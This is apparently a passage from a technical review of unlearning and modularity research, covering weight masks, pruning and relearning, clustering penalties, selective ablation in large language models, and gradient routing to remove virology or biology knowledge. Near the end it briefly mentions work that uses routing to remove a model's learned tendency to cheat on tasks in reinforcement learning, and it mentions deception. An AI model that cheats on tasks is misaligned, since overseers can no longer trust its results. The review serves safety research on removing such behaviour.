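The follow-up also varied the rest of the design, and specialization turned out to depend on several things besides the wiring.

Specialization was greater when the inputs were more separable. It fell when Béna and Goodman made the two digits equal more often than chance, because knowing one digit then gives information about the other. It rose when the network's halves received letters from two different sets.

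Specialization also increased when resources were scarce. When the halves had separate inputs, specialization depended most on the number of connections between them. When both halves received both digits, specialization was lower overall and depended mainly on the size of the halves, appearing when a half became too small to identify both digits on its own.

The two halves also specialized more when they shared an output than when each had its own. With separate outputs, the answer came from whichever half had the higher confidence, and one half often ended up supplying most of the answers, which required it to recognize both digits.

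Most of these findings are discouraging for anyone who wants to remove a skill from a language model, because the model's skills share one input and often overlap in subject matter. The skills also share an output, which is favorable, but the experiments with a shared output had separate inputs.

Specialization also changed while the network was working. It dropped as soon as the halves began exchanging a lot of information, and with noisy input it kept falling at each further step. A group of units may therefore serve one skill early in a computation and several later, so silencing the group throughout would affect all of them.

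### Finding one skill's weights with a mask

A network with no visible modules may still use separate weights for separate skills. To look for such weights, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a network normally and froze it. They then gave each weight $i$ a number $l_i$, which determines the probability of keeping that weight, and trained only these numbers to minimize

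$$\ell_{\text{target}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i.$$

The first term is the loss on one skill, and the second pushes every weight towards removal. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of staying. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose chance of staying is above one half, which should be the ones the skill needs. To ablate the skill, the mask is inverted, which removes those weights and keeps the rest.

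In one experiment the network had to compute two sums modulo 100, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The table shows accuracy in percent, where chance is 1%. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | None | 100 | 100 |
| Feedforward | Those for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 |
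| Feedforward | Those for $c+d$ | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM | Those for $a+b$ | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | Those for $c+d$ | 99 | 2 |

The LSTM was trained without any penalty to encourage modules, yet it passes the forget and retain tests almost perfectly. It had learned addition twice, in separate weights, though one adder could have served both pairs of numbers. Csordás and colleagues did not test relearning.

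They then trained a network to perform both addition and multiplication, with the same inputs and outputs for both and an extra input specifying which operation to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between. A feedforward network reduced to the weights for one operation tended to perform that operation regardless of the instruction. An LSTM reduced in the same way tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

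Comparing the experiments, Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the skills are. This fits Soligo and colleagues' navigation agents, whose modules followed the axes of movement.

Their image classifiers had no such advantage, because all ten classes share the same pixels. To find the weights that served only one class, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the other nine. They left the output layer unmasked so that the mask couldn't simply disconnect the missing class. Accuracy dropped a lot on that class but only a little on the others. Without the weights for airplanes, the network classified many airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. The background detectors evidently remained, since other classes needed them.

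There are three reasons not to take these results as support for deleting clusters. First, the masks remove individual weights. Csordás and colleagues point out that two skills can use different weights of the same unit, with the unit doing little more than passing signals along. Deleting the unit would damage both skills.

Second, training a mask can build a skill as well as find one. Béna and Goodman note that masks can pick out well-performing subnetworks even in untrained networks with random weights. In their own experiments, masks worked substantially better on trained networks, so the masks reflect something the network learned. But even if a masked subnetwork performs a skill well, the intact network may perform it differently.

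Third, the weights a mask selects depend on the examples used to train it. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on easy mathematics problems and tested them on hard ones of the same type. Accuracy fell, so the network used some weights for the hard problems that it didn't use for the easy ones. A developer who located a skill with easy examples could miss part of it.

Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and froze each task's weights before starting the next. New tasks mostly used free weights, and sharing became common only once those ran out. But in Béna and Goodman's networks, a shortage of units made the halves more specialized. The two findings are compatible because spare capacity lets a network learn the same thing in several places, and a shortage removes those extra copies but eventually forces different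 tasks to share weights. For deletion, a shortage might therefore improve the forget test and worsen the retain test.

### Pruning for one task and recovering the other

Michaud and colleagues retrained their networks after the cut, which most ablation studies don't do. The networks learned parity puzzles. The input has 18 task bits and six control bits, and each control bit selects its own three task bits. The network has to determine whether the selected task bits contain an odd number of ones. With three control bits on, it checks nine task bits.

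The puzzles came in two families. One used the first three control bits, separately and all together, and the other used the last three in the same way. The families shared no task bits, so a network could have handled them in separate units.

Michaud and colleagues ranked the hidden units by how much disabling each one changed the loss on the first family's combined puzzle. They removed as many units as they could, least important first, while a little retraining could still restore 98% accuracy on that puzzle. If the families used separate units, this should have completely removed the network's ability on the second family. Often it didn't, and brief retraining also restored some performance on the second family's combined puzzle.

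The retraining used only combined puzzles and lasted 1,000 steps, which is too few to learn such a puzzle from scratch. Any skill that returned must therefore have relied on parts of the network that survived the pruning. In a harder version with 16 relevant bits, none of 40 networks learned the combined puzzle from combined examples alone, even after two billion examples. When the training data also included the simpler puzzles, 27 of 40 learned it. Simpler skills that remain in a network can therefore make a removed skill easier to relearn.

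The degree of mixing varied greatly between networks. Michaud and colleagues tried five widths with five random seeds each, and in some of these networks, pruning for one family reliably removed the other. A single successful deletion, in a spatial network or any other, could therefore be luck in which network was trained.

They then tried to separate the families by further training. They trained the network for another 10,000 steps on the first family's combined puzzle alone, with a penalty called group lasso:

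$$R = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one hidden unit, along with its bias. The gradient of a unit's penalty term is the vector of these parameters divided by its Euclidean norm. The penalty therefore pulls every unit towards zero with the same total force $\lambda$, just as L1 does with single weights. A unit stays nonzero only if the gradient from the training data is strong enough to counter this pull, and units that serve only the second family get no such gradient.

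After this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more units without losing the first family's puzzle. They could not recover the second family's puzzle at any level of pruning, so the extra training probably caused the unlearning and the pruning only removed what was left.

This method of removing skills has an advantage over cutting out spatial clusters, because nobody has to find the right boundary. But it requires further training on examples of everything worth keeping. In this experiment that was one puzzle, but for a general model it would be nearly all the training data, with examples of the unwanted skill filtered out. The penalty also can't remove units that the kept skills use. The parity families had no inputs in common, so this test provides little evidence about skills that overlap.

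### Modules without positions

Other researchers have added penalties that favor modules directly, without giving any unit a location. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a penalty that made simple feedforward networks easier to divide into groups with weak connections between them, with little loss of accuracy. That result alone does not show whether the groups did different jobs.

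Later evidence on that question conflicts. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers and other networks with a "clusterability loss" that discourages connections between clusters. In the first version of their abstract, they reported that the clusters learned different, disjoint and smaller circuits. In a revised abstract, they report that the circuits are smaller but that the clustered models do not show more task specialization.

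Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, go further. They say that enforcing clusters damages accuracy and fails to give modules meaningful roles. As an alternative they propose competition. They divide a layer into modules, and for each image only the module with the strongest activity stays on. The strengths also give each module a probability of selection, $q$, and training minimizes

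$$\ell_{\text{task}} + \alpha\Big(\overline{H(q)} - H(\bar q)\Big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The term $\overline{H(q)}$ is the average entropy for single images, and reducing it makes each choice more decisive. The term $H(\bar q)$ is the entropy of the modules' average use, and increasing it stops one module from taking every image. Neither term uses class labels.

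Their own measurements only weakly support the claim about accuracy. On 100 classes of photographs, average accuracy was 58.8% with ordinary training, 57.7% with the clusterability loss and 57.8% with competition. On another set of 100 classes, the network trained with the clusterability loss scored 49.0% and the ordinary one 47.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

How specialized the modules appear depends on the measure. Rossigneux and Haroun first calculated how much information the most active module gives about an image's class. Out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules, the ordinary network scored 0.04, the clustered one 0.05 and the competitive one 0.65, so clustering added almost no specialization by this measure.

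They also assigned each class to the module that was most often the most active for it. They then silenced one module at a time and compared the damage to that module's classes with the damage to all the others. The drops below are in percentage points, and the layers are the second and third of three hidden layers after the image-processing stage.

| Training | Layer | Classes per module | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
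|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 39, 38, 15, 8 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clustered | 2 | 12, 16, 3, 69 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competition | 2 | 25, 23, 24, 28 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 34, 10, 11, 45 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clustered | 3 | 4, 8, 2, 86 | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition | 3 | 24, 25, 23, 28 | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

By this measure, the clustered network was the most specialized in layer 2 and the second most specialized in layer 3. The two measures conflict largely because the network's modules divide the classes so unevenly. If one module is the most active for 86 of 100 classes, we learn little about the class from knowing that this module is the most active. The other modules can still matter a great deal for the few classes they have. So only one of Rossigneux and Haroun's two measures supports the claim that clustering gives no meaningful specialization.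 The ablations come from a single training run per method, so the exact order may change with more runs.

The most useful comparison in the table is the ordinary network, whose "modules" are arbitrary blocks of units. Silencing one block still hurt its own classes more than the others, and in layer 2 the gap was nearly as large as with competition. This is partly because the method assigns each class to the block that responds most to it. A gap of ten points should therefore be expected even in a network with no designed modules. If deleting a spatial cluster harms one skill most, the result needs to be compared with deleting arbitrary blocks in an ordinary network.

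None of the three networks would pass a retain test. Even in the best row, accuracy on the other classes fell 9 points from about 58%. Silencing the most selective single module, in layer 2 of the clustered network, lowered accuracy by 67 points on its three classes and by 12 points on the other 97.

Competition seems to work better in later layers. Applying it to the first hidden layer lowered accuracy, while applying it to the second or third didn't. Rossigneux and Haroun think early features are too general to divide, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that calculations separate mostly near the output. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version in which all the modules stayed on. Its modules came to favor particular classes but did not work reliably one at a time, because training had made them depend on each other. Deletion could cause the same problem, since the remaining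 modules may depend on the deleted one.

### Selective damage in ordinary language models

Large language models show functional specialization without any of these methods. Han and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they found the 0.1% of units that mattered most. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these units on average, against 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The units for all four domains lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, so the separation was between units within a layer, not between regions of the network.

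They then ablated one task's units and measured accuracy on the other tasks. The drops are in percentage points.

| Domain of the ablated units | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is good evidence that whole domains can be functionally separate in a normally trained model. However, the drops were measured with counterfactual ablation, and setting the same units to zero can do much less damage, as the earlier comparison of ablation methods showed.

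The table is also less encouraging for removal than it looks, because ablating one task's units did a lot of damage to other tasks in its domain. Those are often the tasks a developer most wants to keep. A developer trying to remove only one kind of arithmetic would count the 32 points as a failure.

In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to actual removal by setting weights to zero. They used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. They defined the "coding region" as the weights that rank in the top fraction for program code but not for encyclopedia text. As a control, they removed the same number of other weights of similar sizes from the same parts of the model.

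The table shows the effect of removing the region when the top fraction was 0.5%. Each cell gives the score of the intact model, the score without the region and, in brackets, the score without the control weights. Scores for coding, arithmetic and common sense are percentages from standard tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Coding | Arithmetic word problems | Common sense | Perplexity |
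|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 → 0 (59.8) | 81.5 → 18.0 (74.5) | 78.6 → 68.4 (77.8) | 8.3 → 15.3 (9.4) |
| Mistral-7B | 38.4 → 0 (32.3) | 54.0 → 32.0 (39.0) | 82.4 → 80.8 (80.4) | 6.3 → 7.8 (6.6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 0 (47.0) | 68.5 → 55.5 (63.5) | 69.2 → 67.4 (66.6) | 13.3 → 21.5 (14.9) |

The region passes the control test easily. On the forget test it gets the best possible score, zero, but the coding test requires complete, working programs, so a model that made one small error in each program would also score zero. The region falls short on the retain test, because arithmetic got worse in every model. Kum and colleagues describe the region as biased towards code rather than exclusive to it. The rise in perplexity also means the models got noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the two Llama models.

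The test problems were in Python, but Kum and colleagues had located the region using ten other programming languages. Much of what the region does therefore serves programming in general. Removing the ability to write in just one language would probably be harder.

They also checked whether a region stays valid when the model changes, by locating it in one version of a model and removing the same weights from another version that they had compressed, pruned or fine-tuned differently. For the fine-tuning comparison, they trained two copies of each model on 500 general instructions, one by adjusting all the weights and the other with LoRA, a method that takes less compute. They located the region in the first copy and removed it from the LoRA copy. Coding scores fell to zero in both Llama models and to under a tenth of the previous score in Mistral.

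Across 21 such pairs, locating the region again in the changed model recovered between 22% and 73% of the original weights. Removing the old region still broke coding, even when the method would now have chosen mostly different weights. In 20 of the 21 pairs, removing the weights shared by both regions did more damage than removing the rest of either region, but it brought coding to zero in only four. So the importance ranking finds a set of weights whose removal is enough to break the skill, but it doesn't show the skill's boundaries.

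This robustness to fine-tuning doesn't show that the skill would be hard to relearn once removed. Kum and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general instructions before removing the region, whereas a relearning test would fine-tune them on code after removing it.

### How selective ablation fits with the Llama result

In Michaud and colleagues' Python experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, pruning by importance ended up no better than random pruning. This seems to be evidence against the idea that coding depends on half a percent of the weights, because one would then expect the choice of which weights to prune to matter more.

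Timing explains much of the difference. In this experiment too, pruning by importance worked better than pruning at random immediately after the cut, and the advantage disappeared only with retraining. In one comparison, after 5,365 steps of retraining, the model pruned by importance had returned to its original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. Han and colleagues and Kum and colleagues measured only the immediate damage from their ablations. In all three studies, some components matter more than others at first, but only Michaud and colleagues' results show how much of that difference lasts.

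The experiments also cut from opposite ends of the importance ranking. Kum and colleagues removed a small number of the most important weights, while Michaud and colleagues removed a large number of the least important components, including half of the hidden units in the comparison above. A skill can depend on a small set of parts until the model is retrained, and also draw on features spread across much of the model. Deleting the small set would then have the same effect as ablation C in the invented example, where the skill fails at once but returns after brief retraining.

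The Llama experiment also has a weakness in how it ranked components. Michaud and colleagues estimated importance from gradients because disabling each component in turn would have taken too long. When they checked these estimates against real ablations on a batch of code, the correlation between the logarithms of the scores was 0.80 for hidden units but only 0.05 for channels of the residual stream, the running set of values passed between layers. They pruned both kinds of component, so some of the pruning "by importance" was close to random. A better ranking might have kept its advantage for longer.

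Skills can also be separable without occupying separate units. Saha and colleagues found this in vision and language models, as well as in the small recurrent networks described earlier. Removing particular combinations of activity separated an image's content from its style, and a sentence's grammar from its meaning, although each pair used overlapping units. If Llama's Python skill is separable in this way, neither ranking whole units nor deleting a cluster of them would reveal the separation, regardless of where training had placed the cluster.

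A region like the one Kum and colleagues found may contain the skill itself or only the connections the skill currently uses. To test this, an experimenter could remove the region, fine-tune the model briefly on code, and measure how quickly it relearns coding. The same fine-tuning could be done after removing the control weights instead, and on a model trained without code. If the model missing the region relearned coding about as slowly as the model trained without code learned it, ordinary training would already have produced something close to a removable module, and a length penalty would be useful mainly for making that module easier to find.

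## Gradient routing: choosing in advance where a skill is learned

In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer picks a region of the network before training starts, uses data labels to direct one skill's learning into that region, and deletes the region afterwards. This avoids having to find out which parts of a trained network hold the skill. Later versions of the method fix some of the weaknesses described below.

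### Masking the gradient

A weight's gradient measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss. To calculate it, the training algorithm starts at the loss and works backwards through the network, multiplying at each step by how strongly one value affects the next. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass, in which the network computes its answer, exactly as it was. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by chosen numbers. For training example $i$, the gradient at a value $v$ inside the network becomes

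$$\tilde g_i(v) = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{vu}\;\tilde g_i(u)\;\frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where the sum covers every value $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$, and the gradient at the loss itself is 1. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient, so the example can't change any weight through that path. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the gradient and pushes those weights in the direction that makes the answer worse.

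The numbers $\alpha$ for one example form its mask. Every example could have its own, but Cloud and colleagues mostly use one mask per type of data and apply it to the outputs of a few layers. Where a layer would output $a$, the program outputs

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $m$ is the mask and "stop" passes a value forward but lets no gradient back. The two parts always add up to $a$, so the answer doesn't change, but the layer receives only $m$ times its usual gradient.

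For example, a network might have two regions, A with a single weight $a$ and B with a single weight $b$, and output $a+b$. Both weights start at 0, and the correct output on forget examples is 2. Ordinary training raises both weights equally until each is 1, so deleting A still leaves half of the skill. If forget examples instead have a mask of 1 for A and 0 for B, only $a$ grows, even though B still takes part in every forward pass. Training raises $a$ to 2 and leaves $b$ at 0, so deleting A leaves an output of 0.

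### Splitting an encoding of digits

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the encoding) and then rebuilds the image from it. They used images of handwritten digits and an encoding of 32 numbers, routing digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the last 16. To check the split, they trained another decoder (the part that rebuilds the image) to rebuild all ten digits from only the last 16 numbers. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5–9 and 0.32 on digits 0–4, for which it produced almost the same image every time.

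The split also needed an L1 penalty on the encoding. Without such a penalty, the decoder did equally badly on both sets of digits (0.32). In a variant where each set had its own decoder during training, it did about equally well on both (0.09 and 0.08).

Data filtering also fails here because digits share strokes and curves. When Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on digits 5–9, without an L1 penalty, a decoder could rebuild digits 0–4 from its encoding just as accurately as 5–9. Adding the penalty raised the error on 0–4 to 0.27, so the penalty accounts for much of the separation. With routing, however, one network can handle all ten digits until someone deletes half of the encoding.

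A similar split worked in a classifier for 100 kinds of image, but the classifier's accuracy fell substantially. Brief checks suggested that the routing, not the penalty, caused the drop.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues applied the method to language models in a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it using a 28-million-parameter model and a dataset of 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story containing a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland", about 20% of the dataset.

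1. Expand: they added 64 hidden units to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
2. Route: they trained the model from scratch on all the stories. Retain stories updated every unit. In forget stories, the mask was 1 for the added units and depended on the word for the original units in those five layers. For "tree", which appears only in forget stories, it was −0.75. For "bird", which is about four times as common in forget stories, the settings work out at about 0.27, and for "water" at 0.99.
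3. Ablate: they deleted the added units, then fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage. The best result usually came within two steps.

They compared this with data filtering, the unlearning method RMU, and DEMix. DEMix gives each layer two expert modules, one for labelled forget stories and one for everything else. After training, the developer deletes the forget expert.

When every forget story was labelled, RMU raised the forget loss most, but brief retraining on 64 forget stories undid most of that increase. The filtered model resisted retraining best. After retraining, the routed model had a higher forget loss than the RMU model, but it had also been a worse model before the deletion. After correcting for that, the two methods did equally well. Applying RMU on top of routing worked better than either method alone.

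The ranking changed when some forget stories were unlabelled and went into training as if they were retain stories. Routing then beat every alternative, including data filtering, both immediately and after retraining on 64 stories. DEMix failed, as deleting its forget expert made the model better at forget stories.

To test whether the deletion alone was responsible, Cloud and colleagues repeated the procedure without routing. Deleting the added units then had a negligible effect, so routing had made the routed network depend on them. This is a good control, and none of the studies of length-penalized networks included one like it.

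The retain test went less well. Routing raised the loss on retain stories, and the more data they routed, the more it rose.

Samples of the models' writing suggest that the deletion wasn't clean on forget stories either. Cloud and colleagues gave each model an opening sentence about a big oak tree. The filtered model wrote fluently but showed no knowledge of trees. In its story, the tree is called Bob and goes to a store for thread. The routed model, after deletion, wasn't fluent, and continued with "So one day it got a yummy." Its second attempt was just as garbled but put squirrels on a branch, so some correct associations with trees remained. These are only two samples per model, from versions trained on four times as many stories.

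The negative mask could be part of the problem. Suppose the mask for region B in the invented network is −0.75 instead of 0. Each time $a$ rises by 1, $b$ falls by 0.75, so the answer reaches 2 only when $a$ is 8 and $b$ is −6. Deleting region A then leaves an answer of −6, further from 2 than the answer of a network that never learned the skill. A real network wouldn't go to such extremes, but its forget loss after deletion could still reflect active suppression as well as missing knowledge.

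Cloud and colleagues had the same worry, which they describe as an internal "tug of war" between the original and added units. If suppression explained the results, the loss should be especially high on the routed words. In their preliminary measurements, the routed model instead had a lower average loss than the filtered model on those words, and a higher one on the other words in forget stories. This is some evidence against suppression, but it also suggests that the model had not fully lost the routed words.

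### Removing virology from a larger model

In the second language experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, mixed with about half of the virology texts in the WMDP-bio dataset. They routed only 20 kinds of token, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", to the first 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. For the other units in those layers, the mask on these tokens was so close to zero that it blocked the gradient.

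After training, they deleted the 640 units. They then repaired the model by training it for 32 steps on general web text (about 4 million tokens), and retrained it for 20 steps on two virology texts. The last column of the table gives the lowest loss during this retraining, with the change from the intact model in brackets.

| Test text | Intact | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
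| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Deletion alone did more damage to general text than to virology. An increase of 1.939 in loss means the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token fell to about a seventh of its previous value. At this point the model fails the retain test badly.

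This is probably because the masks control where the model learns the 20 tokens but don't keep it from learning other things there. General text updated all 640 units throughout training, so those units also helped predict general text. The later layers had also adapted to the units' output, and the model had never been trained without it.

Cloud and colleagues rely on the last column because it better distinguishes missing knowledge from a broken connection between layers. A little training on almost any text should repair a broken connection. If the knowledge of virology is gone, it should take longer to return, because general text contains little of it. After the repair and relearning, the loss on general text was almost back to its original value, while the increase in loss on virology was nearly six times as large as the increase on general text.

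This comparison favors the method because the repair data for general text was 4 million varied tokens, while the repair data for virology was the same two texts repeated. Retraining on general text would probably help general text most, whatever the kind of damage. Cloud and colleagues later reported a fairer test, in which they retrained the damaged model on its original mixture of web pages and virology. Loss on general text again returned almost to its old level, while loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its old level. The effect therefore seems real but smaller than the first test suggested.

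It is also hard to say how much virology the model lost. An increase of 0.182 in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 17%, but without a model of the same size trained on filtered data, we can't tell how close that is to complete removal. Cloud and colleagues also did not delete 640 other units as a control. The story experiment is the stronger test, even though its model was much smaller, because it included both a filtered model and a control without routing.

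### Absorption

Routing beat data filtering on partly labelled stories even though unlabelled forget stories updated the whole network. Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption, in which unlabelled examples of a skill come to rely on the region that learned from the labelled ones. They propose three steps:

1. The labelled examples create features in the chosen region that are useful for the wider skill.
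2. The region takes part in every forward pass, so these features also improve predictions on unlabelled examples.
3. Those examples now produce less error, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

*Selective modularity*, a research agenda that follows up the 2024 work, defines absorption by the last step, in which an existing feature keeps a learning update from creating another version of it. Similarly, in the simplified networks that Saxe and colleagues analyzed, the pathway that learned first left little for the others to learn.

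The invented network gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the forget examples have labels, mixed evenly through training. Region A learns from all the forget examples and region B only from the unlabelled ones, so $b$ grows $1-f$ times as fast as $a$. When the answer reaches 2 and learning stops, B's share of the skill is

$$\frac{b}{a+b} = \frac{1-f}{2-f}.$$

With 90% of the examples labelled, deleting region A leaves 9% of the skill, and with half labelled it leaves a third. With data filtering, the network would eventually learn the whole skill in both cases, because the unlabelled examples alone are enough to teach region B the full answer. Absorption would be complete if all the labelled examples came first, since region A would already give the right answer when the unlabelled ones arrived. This calculation assumes that labelled and unlabelled examples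 need exactly the same feature, which won't be true of real data.

The same network shows why DEMix fails. DEMix sends unlabelled examples through B alone, so A's knowledge can't reduce their error and B learns the whole skill. In the story experiment, the retain expert trained on the unlabelled forget stories and the much larger retain set, while the forget expert trained only on the labelled forget stories. The retain expert became better than the forget expert even at forget stories, so deleting the forget expert helped. *Selective modularity* warns that any design has this problem if it processes forget data during training with the region switched off.

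Several other results support absorption, though each has another possible explanation or a limitation.

The virology increase was almost as large when Cloud and colleagues left out the 20 routed tokens (0.171 compared with 0.182). So routing a few tokens affected the model's predictions of many others.

In another model, with 303 million parameters, they routed only the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the tokens most strongly associated with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Adding a constant to the number made the model write about California and other states. Any language model probably represents state names similarly, so a direction that represents California would also respond to Oregon. The experiment doesn't show that the rest of the network lacked a representation of these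 places.

They also trained an agent in a small grid world to reach two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. They could see which kind it had reached in only some episodes. In those episodes, they routed the update to an expert module for that kind of square. In the rest, both experts learned. Afterwards they used only the diamond expert. When the type was visible 5% of the time, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. The design also needed a gate that learned which expert to use. Without it, the experts specialized early in training but, on average, later lost their specialization.

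The story experiment is the most direct evidence, but its negative masks make it harder to interpret. In the invented network with half the labels missing, a mask of −0.75 leaves B with 11% of the skill, and a mask of 0 leaves it with 33%. So some of the advantage over filtering may have come from pushing the original units away from the skill rather than from absorption.

Later work that only blocks gradients avoids this problem. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a variant called selective gradient masking to put Spanish in one region of a model that also learned English. They measured how strongly new text would update each region without masks. Relative to the size of its weights, the Spanish region received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, as expected from absorption. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from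 both languages. If absorption were the full explanation, Spanish should have produced only weak updates there. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size.

GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, also did better than filtering when half the labels were missing. By their measure, an ordinary model would need 0.60 of its training to match the skill that remained with GRAM, and 0.85 to match what remained with filtering. They attribute the difference to absorption but say nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

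### Sensitivity to settings

Cloud and colleagues say that results depend heavily on which data the developer routes, which region receives it and how strong the masks are. This makes it hard to balance removal against retained performance. For example, routing to attention heads instead of hidden units damaged the retained skills too much. Cloud and colleagues offer no formula for these choices and recommend small trial runs, similar to those used to choose a network's architecture.

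The routing of each token also does not depend on the words around it. This worked surprisingly well for virology, which has a distinctive vocabulary. It would work less well for a skill such as deception, since a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words.

Part of the damage to retained skills comes from where the 2024 experiments applied the masks. Blocking the gradient at a unit's output also stops it from passing through that unit to earlier layers, so their updates omit the effect they have on the answer through that unit. The weights that carry the unit's output onward still learn from forget data, so some of the skill is learned outside the chosen region.

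Gradient routing can considerably harm the model's performance. When Shilov and colleagues used the original form of routing to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model ended with about the same losses as a filtered model had reached after only 20% of its training. They reduced the damage by masking the updates to individual weights and leaving the rest of the backward pass alone. *Selective modularity* also recommends this, and suggests occasionally training the model with the region switched off so that it learns to work without it. With imperfect labels, training this way is risky, because any unlabelled forget example it includes teaches the skill to the part of the network that will remain.

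### Skills that depend on each other

No choice of masks can separate two skills that need the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues call such skills entangled and give biology and biological weapons as an example. If a developer filters out only texts about biological weapons, a model might still learn enough from general biology to help make one. If the developer filters out all biology, the model becomes useless for biologists. Routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of abilities and delete only those. Cloud and colleagues say this doesn't avoid the trade-off but plausibly allows a better one, with less harm to the wanted skill for a given amount of removal.

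That claim is reasonable, but the experiments don't establish it for skills as closely related as these. The story experiment removed one topic from simple texts. The virology experiment measured retained performance on general web pages, so it doesn't show what happened to the rest of biology, where the most harm seems likely. Several of the routed tokens, such as "cell", "DNA" and "gene", are basic vocabulary for all of biology. Routing can determine where a common feature sits, but deleting that feature would still damage every skill that needs it, as with the shared $x_1^2$ unit described earlier.

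For such cases, Cloud and colleagues suggest routing a disposition instead of a capability. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same abilities, but a model's tendency to use them for attacks might be separable. Ward, Hu and colleagues later applied this idea to a tendency to cheat on tasks in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), using models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and one of 32 billion in fine-tuning. However, the network keeps the abilities needed for the unwanted behavior, so fine-tuning on examples of that behavior might quickly restore the tendency. Repair is also harder, since further training after the deletion could change the model's disposition again, as Cloud and colleagues warn.

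## Later routed modules compared with spatial clusters

Two later versions of gradient routing train the network with the removable region switched off some of the time, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Researchers have tested them on far larger networks than any with spatial clusters and run the relearning tests that the spatial studies lack.

### Masking updates weight by weight

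Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking. In each block of a language model, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 hidden units for the forget data. They then sort the training examples into three groups:

- Labelled forget examples run through the whole network but update only the reserved region. The program calculates every gradient as usual and then sets the gradients of all other weights to zero.
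- Examples that clearly belong to the retain set run with the region's weights at zero, so the rest of the network has to predict them alone.
- Unlabelled examples, usually the majority, run through the whole network and update all of it.

After training, they set the region's weights to zero for good.

The main test trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, about 3.7% of the tokens, as labeled by Wikipedia's topic classifier. The test compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would produce the same loss.

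| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| General knowledge | 110% | 115% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because they spent the freed training steps on more general articles.

The middle row shows large damage to neighboring subjects. The model trained on all the medical and chemical articles but ended up much worse at them than the weakly filtered model. Some of this is unavoidable, since knowing medicine involves knowing biology. Selective masking beats the strict filter on both biology and its neighbors, but a developer who cares a lot about medicine could reasonably prefer the weak filter.

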